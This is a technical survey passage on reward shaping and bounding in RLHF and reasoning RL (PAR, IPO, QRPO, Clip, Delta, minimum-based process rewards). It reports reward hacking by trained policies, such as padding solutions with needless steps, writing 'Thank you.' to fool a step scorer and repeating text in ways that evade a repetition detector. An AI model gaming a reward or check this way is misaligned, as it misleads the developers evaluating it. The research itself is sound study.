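When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues combined the two properties, the transformed rewards also improved best-of-N. The transformation can't do this with a single reward, because it doesn't change the ranking. They attribute the improvement mainly to the "and" effect, because best-of-N with at most 191 draws stays close to the starting model and leaves little room for reward hacking.

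Neither part of the method worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference. The theory predicts this, because subtracting a constant from all scores for a prompt doesn't change the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores gave worse results than using no transformation.

### Preference as reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the winning probability itself, averaged over M responses from the reference policy:

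$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(m)}\big)$$

With one reference response, PAR is the sigmoid of the centred reward. Training starts from the reference policy, so centred rewards begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The table shows how much a small improvement increases the reward per point of raw score.

| Centred reward | Raw score | LSC | PAR |
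|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

LSC and PAR behave almost identically well above the reference, but well below it, a one-point improvement in the raw reward raises LSC by nearly one point and PAR by almost nothing. Suppose an update raises the centred reward from 0 to 5 on nine prompts and lowers it from 0 to −50 on a tenth. The total raw score and the total LSC reward both fall, but the total PAR reward rises by about 3.9, because no response can lose more than the 0.5 it started with. A lower limit on the reward weakens the incentive to avoid disasters, just as a cap on a penalty does.

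PAR's lower limit also helps when β is small. If ordinary responses match the reference, PAR gives them a reward of 0.5 and gives an exploit at most 1. In the earlier example with β = 0.05, a one-in-a-million exploit took about 2% of the probability under these rewards. LSC gives ordinary responses log 0.5 = −0.69 and the exploit 0, which widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.69, and the exploit takes about half of the probability.

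### Bounded preferences and the KL penalty

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues credit an earlier analysis with emphasising the need for a bounded reward. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider policies that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \text{ beats } y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

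where μ is a fixed policy that supplies the opponents and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ is just the difference between the two scores. The objective is then ordinary RLHF, and DPO has the same best policy.

The logit of the preference probability p goes to infinity as p approaches 1. If people always prefer y to y′, the best policy never produces y′, however large β is, because a KL penalty can't offset an infinite reward.

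People rarely agree so completely, but small samples often make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer y to y′, there is about a 51% chance that three recorded judgements all favour y. The next table shows how much the best policy favours y over y′, relative to the reference policy, when y and y′ are the only responses, μ picks each with probability 1/2, and β = 1.

| Preference for y in the data | Logit | Winning probability |
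|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.35 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1.65 |

The mistake in the data has a small effect when the reward is the winning probability, but an unlimited effect when the reward is the logit of that probability. Azar and colleagues therefore recommend a bounded Ψ. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the winning probability as the reward.

They also explain why RLHF often handles such data better than DPO in practice. A reward network doesn't fit the data perfectly, so its scores stay finite. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward network.

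PAR is closely related to IPO. Azar and colleagues note that a developer could optimise IPO's objective by reinforcement learning, where the reward is the probability that a response is preferred to one sampled from a policy μ. If μ is the reference policy and a Bradley–Terry reward model estimates the probability, that reward is PAR.

Azar and colleagues' method, IPO, takes less compute because it needs no reward model. It fits the policy directly to the recorded pairs with a squared loss. For each pair, it trains the winner's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), to exceed the loser's by 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, which means the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's should be e⁵, or about 148, times what it is under the reference policy. A gap above the target increases the loss, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through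 Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise attributes IPO's regularisation to the squared loss.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), whose method is not PAR despite the title, objects that this loss controls only the gap. If both responses become a thousand times less likely, the gap stays the same while nearly all of their probability moves to other responses. Azar and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique, but they assume the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of those responses.

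A bounded function also makes the choice of opponent matter. The opponent's score cancels out when two responses are compared by raw score, but not when they are compared by their probability of winning. For example, a response that scores 5 has a winning probability 0.11 higher than one that scores 2 if the opponent scores 0, and 0.45 higher if the opponent scores 5. The formula for IPO's best policy in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore depends on both the reference policy and the distribution that supplies the opponents.

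### Quantile rewards

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) bounds the reward with ranks. Its method, QRPO, gives each response a reward equal to the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it matches or outscores. A response that matches or outscores 90% of them gets 0.9, whatever the raw scores are.

They chose this reward mainly because it makes the mathematics easier. The formula for the best policy contains a constant Z, the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy. With raw scores, a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate Z. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the scores are continuous, so for every prompt

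$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

Once Z is known, the developer can calculate each response's target probability and train the policy towards it, one response at a time. A response should become more likely only if its quantile reward exceeds β·log Z, which is about 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01.

The same formula limits how likely an exploit can become. The highest possible reward is 1, so no response can become more than e^(1/β)/Z (approximately 1/β) times as likely. At β = 0.01, a one-in-a-million exploit can rise to only about one in 10,000, whereas the general limit for a reward between 0 and 1 is a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Quantiles are much safer because one ordinary response in ten always gets a reward above 0.9, which leaves less probability for the exploit. Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO's best policy as approximately best-of-N with N = 1/β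 + 1, and best-of-N likewise can't make any response more than N times as likely.

Quantiles become less informative as the policy improves, because once nearly all of its responses beat nearly all of the reference policy's, they get rewards close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest policy. This restores the signal, but each replacement lets the policy move further from the original model, so the limit of 1/β applies only within a round.

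QRPO was compared with three other methods that learn from a fixed dataset, with 225 training runs for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, QRPO had the highest length-controlled win rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on both datasets. It scored 50.6% on one, against 49.2% for the next best method, and 49.8% on the other, against 47.0%. For Mistral 7B, QRPO was 0.4 points ahead on one dataset and tied with two methods on the other. On LeetCode programming problems, it passed an average of 32.7% of test cases, compared with 30.2% for DPO.

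QRPO also showed less bias towards long answers than DPO. The bound can't be the main reason, because REBEL, which learns from unbounded differences in raw score, showed equally little bias. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that both methods benefit from the scores of a reward model designed to resist length bias, whereas DPO uses only which response won. Their experiments show that training with bounded rewards can produce good models, but they didn't measure whether quality eventually falls as optimisation continues.

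### PAR's results

Fu and colleagues tested over-optimisation directly. They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences. Their reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. They ran PPO for one epoch (one pass through the prompts) with a KL coefficient of 0.005, and PAR used ten reference responses per prompt.

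Their preliminary runs lasted two epochs and compared KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1. In these runs, a lower hard ceiling helped in much the same way as a stronger KL penalty.

The main comparison used AlpacaEval 2.0, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates in the table are against the starting model and are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, scores responses from 0 to 10.

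| Method | Reward for the policy | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Sigmoid of the centred reward | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| Min–max | Score rescaled by the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| WARM | Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Starting model | None | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| LSC | Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
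| Unshaped | Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Mean–std | Score standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | Score kept within one deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |

Two other changes to reward model training also ended at 0.0%. These failures were severe. A policy trained on raw scores produced a meaningless string of ornate technical phrases when asked for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace. In a separate run, a policy asked to compare prices for trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas described Caribbean resorts at length and gave no prices.

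Clipping's failure is consistent with the earlier concern about moving caps, since the clipping range moves with the policy's scores. The two best methods, PAR and min–max, are the only ones in the table that always keep the reward between 0 and 1.

Min–max, however, divides scores by their range instead of saturating, which strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward by the same factor. If the scores had ranged over 20 points, min–max with a coefficient of 0.005 would be equivalent to raw scores with a coefficient of 0.1, the setting that helped in the preliminary runs. Part of its advantage, and perhaps part of PAR's, could therefore come from a stronger effective penalty. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did, would have controlled for this.

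The difference in KL coefficients may also explain why LSC did poorly here. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used coefficients between about 0.02 and 0.14, so even their weakest penalty was four times as strong as the one in this comparison.

An earlier version of the paper reported that PAR led competing methods by at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0. In the latest version, PAR leads min–max by 3.8 points.

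#### Shape, position and training time

Tests of other S-shaped functions showed that bounding the reward isn't enough by itself. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred reward. Its slope is about 0.0004 at z = 0 and 0.75 at z = 3, so early improvements barely increase the reward, while improvements to responses that the reward model already rates far above the reference increase it a lot. Win rates rose slowly at first, and reward hacking appeared later in training. A sigmoid without centring also did much worse than PAR. Reducing the number of reference responses from ten to one made little difference.

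A second epoch separated the three best methods. The win rates of min–max and WARM fell, whereas PAR's stayed high and fairly stable.

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's winning probabilities with win rates judged by DeepSeek-V3. The win rate rose with the predicted probability up to about 0.8, but above that, higher probabilities no longer reliably predicted more wins. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a centred reward of only about 1.4, where PAR's slope is still 0.16, almost two-thirds of its maximum. PAR therefore reduces the incentive to enter the region where the reward model is poorly calibrated but doesn't remove it, because a policy that starts at 0.5 can gain up to 0.5 points, and 0.2 of those are above 0.8.

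#### Other models and algorithms

A second set of experiments used four base models and Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, raw scores led to reward hacking in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but PAR prevented it. Qwen3-4B improved gradually with either reward. Fu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to reward shaping.

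PAR helped less with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to each prompt instead of training a critic. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores, and it also fell with PAR but ended near 0.62. Qwen3-4B finished slightly lower with PAR (about 0.81) than with raw scores (about 0.84).

DPO, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, often did as well or better. It reached about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B and had the best final win rate on Gemma2-9B in the comparison with GRPO, though PPO with PAR beat it on Gemma2-2B. These results don't refute the argument that DPO can overfit, because the DPO runs lasted only 0.1 to 0.2 epochs, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can limit overfitting.

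To check the judge, two of the paper's authors rated 200 comparisons from the PAR runs on Gemma2-2B. They preferred the trained policy 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Their individual verdicts agreed with the judge's on about 75% of the examples.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint in a run. A developer who stopped training at the right moment could get similar quality from raw scores. PAR mainly helps by making that moment easier to find. The win rate stays high for longer, and the training reward levels off during that period, so the developer can use that as a signal to stop instead of running repeated evaluations.

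### A steadier critic or less exploitation

Fu and colleagues think much of PAR's benefit comes from making the critic easier to train. Large rewards make returns vary more, so the critic has a harder regression problem, and its errors produce overly large policy updates. The critic's loss was indeed smaller and steadier with PAR.

They support this explanation with a theorem. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) in size. The variance of a quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared width, so

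$$\mathrm{Var}[G] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where G is the return. The UltraFeedback experiments used γ = 0.999, for which the bound is 1,000,000. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 1,000 in a task where PAR's reward never exceeds 1, so the theorem explains very little about the critic's stability.

A direct calculation gives a much tighter limit on the variance. PAR gives its reward once, after the last token, and applies only small KL penalties before that. The reward's contribution to the return lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25 for any discount factor. If raw scores had a standard deviation of 3, their variance would be 9, which is 36 times that limit.

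But low variance can't be the whole explanation, because dividing raw scores by a constant would also lower their variance. Standardising the scores keeps their variance near 1, and that method ended with a win rate of 0.03%.

The training curves suggest two different failures. Several runs trained on raw scores first showed ordinary reward hacking, and then their proxy reward fell along with the win rate. In one run of Gemma2-2B under A2C, a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic, the proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 as quality declined, then dropped to 1.7. The win rate ended at 0.40, compared with about 0.74 for PAR. A policy that was only exploiting the reward model would have kept its high score, so the later collapse points to unstable training. PAR prevented this collapse, plausibly because its critic was steadier.

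A steadier critic doesn't explain the improvement for Llama3.1-8B under GRPO, which has no critic. In this case, PAR must have reduced or slowed exploitation in some other way. Policies trained with LSC used shortcuts less, which also suggests less exploitation, although those policies had critics too.

At a KL coefficient of 0.005, the theoretical limits on exploitation offer almost no protection. Raising a response's reward from 0.5 to 1 would multiply its relative probability under the optimal policy by e¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁴³. PAR's runs must have stopped far short of that policy, so its protection against exploits in these experiments depended on the sigmoid's small slope at high scores and the limited length of training.

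#### How group normalisation can undo saturation

PAR's weaker effect under GRPO appears to support the critic explanation, but it could also come from how GRPO normalises rewards. For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a saturating function has squeezed the rewards close together, the standard deviation is small and the division spreads them out again. This possibility follows from the formula, but Fu and colleagues don't test it.

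Take a group of five responses with centred rewards of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| Centred reward | PAR reward | GRPO signal from raw scores | GRPO signal from PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | −1.41 | −1.88 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.71 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 1.41 | 0.82 |

The PAR rewards differ by at most 0.047, but after normalisation the gap between the best and worst response is 2.70, nearly the same as the 2.83 from raw scores. Saturation still has some effect, since the top three responses are closer together than they would be with raw scores. If four responses tie and one exploit scores higher, normalisation removes even that effect. The exploit's signal is 2 and the others get −0.5, whether the exploit leads by 0.01 or 10,000 points. The size of the lead matters only when it is so small that the constant GRPO adds to prevent division by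 zero has a noticeable effect.

Normalisation also reduces the influence that the KL penalty gains when the reward saturates. In Fu and colleagues' version of PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward before any normalisation, so a flatter reward loses influence relative to the penalty. Their version of GRPO adds the penalty separately, after normalisation has already scaled the reward back up to full strength.

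On the other hand, GRPO already limits the influence of extreme scores. In a group of five, no signal can exceed 2, however large the raw score. Raw scores are therefore less dangerous under GRPO than under PPO, and PAR has less to fix. Testing PAR with a critic-free algorithm that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would help separate these explanations. If PAR still made little difference, the evidence for the explanation based on the critic would be much stronger.

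## Limiting the total reward of a long trajectory

A cap on the reward for each step does not cap the total. Suppose each step of a task gives at most 1 point and finishing the task gives 10. An agent that finds a loop giving 1 point per step collects 200 points in 200 steps, twenty times the reward for finishing. Clipping each reward, as developers do for Atari games, doesn't prevent this. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that designers might have to cap the total instead.

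Discounting limits the total reward to C/(1 − γ) if the reward at each step is at most C. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100, and 200 steps of looping give a total reward of about 87, still far more than finishing the task gives. With γ = 1, a common choice for language models, only the maximum output length limits the total.

Capping the total reward directly prevents the agent from earning more by repeating a loop than by finishing the task. However, with a limit of 10 points per trajectory, the agent can repeat the loop until it has 10 points, and it then has no reason to finish.

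### Making a loop worth less than the goal

A designer can instead make the step rewards so small that even an endless loop is worth less than the goal. Chitra (2025), in *Reasoning without Regret*, derives the condition for language models that reason in steps. Staying forever in a state that pays r earns r/(1 − γ). If reaching the target is worth V and the designer wants a safety margin of ε, the step reward must satisfy

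$$r < (1-\gamma)(V-\varepsilon)$$

With V = 10, γ = 0.99 and no margin, r must be below 0.1. With γ = 0.999, it must be below 0.01.

Chitra also derives a lower limit on the rewards, since very small ones disappear in the random noise of the search. His algorithm, BARS, rescales the rewards in each round to stay between the two limits. As γ approaches 1, the upper limit shrinks towards zero, so for long problems there may be no reward that satisfies both limits.

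The upper limit makes sense only if reaching the target has a value of its own. BARS uses the best return available under the rescaled step rewards, but that return cannot exceed the highest step reward divided by 1 − γ, so no scale meets the condition as written. A developer would have to set the value of reaching the target separately. The argument is theoretical, and the best evidence on loops comes from training language models to solve maths problems.

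### Needless steps in mathematical reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, usually by estimating whether the solution is correct so far. This could help training because a reward for the final answer alone doesn't show which steps were good. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with PPO. The policy received 5 points for a correct final answer, and after every step it also received the process reward model's score, which was between 0 and 1.

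The process reward model's training data was labelled automatically. For each step of a sampled solution, a 7-billion-parameter model tried eight times to complete the solution from that point, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This rule may explain part of what went wrong. Adding "Step done." to a sound partial solution contributes nothing, but the rule labels it correct because the right answer is still within reach.

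The policy learned to pad its solutions with short, needless steps, and eventually with steps of a single word or an emoji. In one example, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and later ones such as "Step nothing." scored 0.1 to 0.2. Since no score is negative, even these steps added to the return, which reached 146.42. The reward for a correct answer was only 5, about as much as 33 nonsense steps at 0.15 each.

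#### Clip

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score p and replaces anything above zero with zero:

$$r_{\mathrm{clip}} = \min(p-\eta,\; 0)$$

With η = 0.7, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.2 gets −0.5. Subtracting η is essential because a hard cap alone, min(p, 0.7), would give 0.7 to every step that scores at least 0.7, and 200 such steps would total 140. With Clip, the step rewards can never total more than zero, however many steps there are. The total has no lower limit, because each step that scores below 0.7 reduces it further.

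#### Delta

The second remedy, Delta, pays each step the difference between its own score and the next step's. For a solution of K steps with scores p₁ to p_K, the last step earns nothing from the process reward model and the one before it earns its full score. The total is then

$$(p_1-p_2)+(p_2-p_3)+\dots+(p_{K-2}-p_{K-1})+p_{K-1} = p_1$$

Every score except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel and the total depends only on the first score. A solution of 5 steps and one of 500 earn the same total if their first steps have the same score. The scores cancel exactly only when rewards are not discounted.

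PPO reinforces a step according to the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, by the same cancellation, these add up to the step's own score p_k, plus the reward for a correct answer. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and none for later steps' scores, even though its immediate reward is higher when the next step is worse. Under the plain sum, a step that begins a run of 100 needless steps gets credit for all of them.

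A small incentive to delay the answer remains, because one more high-scoring step gets credit of up to 1, while the final step gets only the reward for the answer. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, since a good step then gets no more credit than the final one. This follows from the formulas, but Gao, Xu and colleagues don't test whether it matters in practice.

#### Results with Clip and Delta

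The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. For greedy accuracy, the model chooses the most likely token each time. For sampled accuracy, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Training lasted five epochs unless the table gives an earlier epoch.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
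| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Plus step scores (epoch 1) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus standardised step scores (epoch 2) | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Plus standardised step scores (epoch 5) | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

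Rewarding the policy with raw step scores more than halved its greedy accuracy within one epoch. Standardising the scores only delayed the collapse, while Clip and Delta each prevented it. Adding a learned score for the whole solution changed almost nothing, probably because the policy already received an exact reward for correct answers.

The evidence that step scores improve the final model is weaker. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding step scores with Clip and Delta to a reward for correct answers raised average accuracy on MATH by about 0.4 percentage points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with sampling. Greedy accuracy fell by 0.4 points for one model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. The test set has 5,000 problems, so greedy differences this small could be due to chance.

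The much larger gains over the untrained models came mostly from rewarding correct answers. For example, the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 52.8% to 81.2%, but rewarding correct answers alone brought it to 80.0%. The untrained model scored low largely because it tended to produce strange characters when sampling.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replace the sum of a process reward model's step scores with their minimum, so good steps can't make up for a bad one. They noticed that developers usually rank finished solutions by their lowest-scoring step, but add the scores up in reinforcement learning.

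If step w is the worst step, every step up to and including w gets a return equal to its score, p_w, and every later step gets zero. The earlier steps get the same return as step w because they led to it. Each return is either zero or within the range of a single score, however long the solution is.

The next table compares six designs on an invented five-step solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The last two columns show the total process reward with 200 needless steps added before the final step. The cap and the Clip threshold are both 0.7.

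| Design | Original | 200 extra steps scoring 0.95 | 200 extra steps scoring 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 194.0 | 44.0 |
| Sum with each score capped | 3.4 | 143.4 | 43.4 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Clip | −0.1 | −0.1 | −100.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average cannot exceed 1, but padding still raises it if the padding scores well. When Gao, Xu and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution enough times, the padded solution's average rose above the original's. Subtracting a penalty for each step also failed in this test.

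In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by multiplying each score p by a weight proportional to exp(−p/T), with T = 0.1, so that the lowest scores dominate the sum. The total stays bounded, but many copies of a good step can still outweigh one poor step. In the table's example, adding 200 steps that score 0.95 to the original solution raises the total from 0.66 to 0.90.

#### Training with the minimum

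Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged individual reasoning steps. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH, using step scores, verified final answers or both.

With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25. In one training example that shows why, the solution began with three planning steps, followed by six steps of working that contained errors. Summing gave the planning steps positive returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and all later steps negative returns, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. The weighted minimum gave all nine steps negative returns, with the most negative at the first error.

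The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% |
| Verified answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores for all problems, verified answers for a tenth | 53.3% |

Runs with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps needed with verified answers alone. The combined reward's large advantage comes almost entirely from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. It scored 82.5% there, against 60% for each of the other two rewards. On the other four benchmarks, the averages for all three rewards were between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combined reward also scored highest on both other base models, by 2 to 3 points.

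Results from the best checkpoint don't show what happened later in training. Reward hacking eventually appeared in every run that used step scores alone, at around training step 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues describe. The process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for such a step can't take into account that no solution follows.

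This exploit is almost the opposite of padding. An added step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a single harmless sentence is the safest way to earn a high score. In the main runs, verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the exploit, because an empty response earns nothing on those problems.

Repetition also came back in a run that combined both rewards but doubled the step scores. Long, repetitive responses with correct final answers began to earn the full reward for correctness, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

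#### Process rewards in recent surveys

Recent surveys still treat process rewards as useful but easy to exploit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) repeats the finding that summing step scores is a main cause of reward hacking and that taking the minimum instead substantially reduces it. It adds that outcome-only rewards are harder to hack because the policy has fewer things to manipulate, and that accurate step rewards require expertise and careful labelling. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a code-generation method that rewards good reasoning only if the program also runs correctly.

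*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length text, warns that a policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. It presents a process reward equal to the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct. This reward is never positive, so padding can't increase the total. A step with an estimated 98% chance of being correct receives about −0.02, so 200 such steps total about −4. Like Clip, the logarithm caps the total at zero and makes short solutions safer than long ones.

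### Why the sign of the range matters

An agent that can end its episode has to compare the rewards for continuing with the reward for stopping, which is usually zero. Rewards between 0 and 1 therefore favour continuing, and rewards between −1 and 0 favour stopping. Suppose the expected reward is 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99. Continuing forever is then worth 50. If the designer subtracts 1 from each step's reward, continuing is worth −50, while stopping is still worth 0.

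The shift matters only when the agent's choices affect the length of the episode. Otherwise it lowers every policy's return equally.

#### Agents that can die

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of this for idealised agents of the AIXI type in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an agent dies when it receives no further observations and can take no further actions. The probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the missing probability is the chance of dying.

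They show that a reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of zero. The zero follows from leaving the missing outcomes out of the sum, so no designer has to choose it. An agent that knows its environment and has at least one action with nonzero value avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death if rewards are bounded and never negative. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. A designer can remove this difference by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

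AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can learn only from histories in which it has survived. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated probability of dying on the course it actually follows falls to zero, even if the true risk is high. It can still predict that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal. If rewards are negative, that prediction would make the action attractive.

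Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using a negative reward range as a safety mechanism. An agent with such rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

#### Loops in imitation learning

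Learned rewards can have this bias without anyone intending it. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy gets more reward for actions that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

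Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show how the positive version rewards loops. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping policy moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives the move from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2, the move to the goal 2/3 and the move backwards 0, because the expert never makes it. The rewards are therefore about 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99,

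- expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78
- loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The discriminator works perfectly and gives the backward move no reward, but the loop still yields more reward than the behaviour the policy is supposed to imitate. This is because the policy receives the reward for the first move twice, and reaching the goal later reduces its total reward very little.

A positive reward can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, with an untrained discriminator that always returned 0.5. The policy got the same positive reward at every step and used no demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy that copied the expert's actions directly, because it could increase its total reward just by staying upright longer.

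The same kind of positive reward did not work when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. The policy completely failed to imitate people even after 600 demonstrations.

A third common reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's clumsy actions from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the policy often learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

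Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of setting that reward to zero. Because the discriminator is trained on whether the expert's episodes end, it can reward or penalise ending accordingly. If r_end is the learned reward per step in that state, ending the episode adds γ·r_end/(1 − γ) to the return. With this change, the policy quickly learned both robot-arm tasks from human demonstrations. Computing the extra term directly from the formula was much less stable than letting the critic learn it.

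## Planners that search against a learned reward

A planner can exploit a reward model without any training, because it searches for high-scoring actions while the robot is running. Whether a bound on the score limits this search depends on how the planner uses the score. Some planners use the size of the score, while others use only the resulting ranking of candidate plans.

### How sampling planners work

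Model predictive control means planning a short way ahead, taking one action and then planning again. Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*, describe versions that work by random sampling. At each step, such a planner

1. draws N action sequences of H steps each from a distribution over plans
2. uses a model of the dynamics to predict where each sequence would lead
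3. adds up the predicted rewards to give each plan a score
4. shifts the distribution towards plans with high scores
5. carries out the first action, moves the rest of the plan forward by one step and starts again.

Two common planners differ mainly in the fourth step. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) takes a weighted average of all the sequences. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017), the weight falls exponentially with a plan's cost, so a plan with score J gets a weight proportional to exp(J/λ). Lowering the temperature λ concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring plans, and as λ approaches zero the planner picks the best of its N plans. MPPI needs only one round of sampling and averaging, which the tutorial *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists as one of its main advantages.

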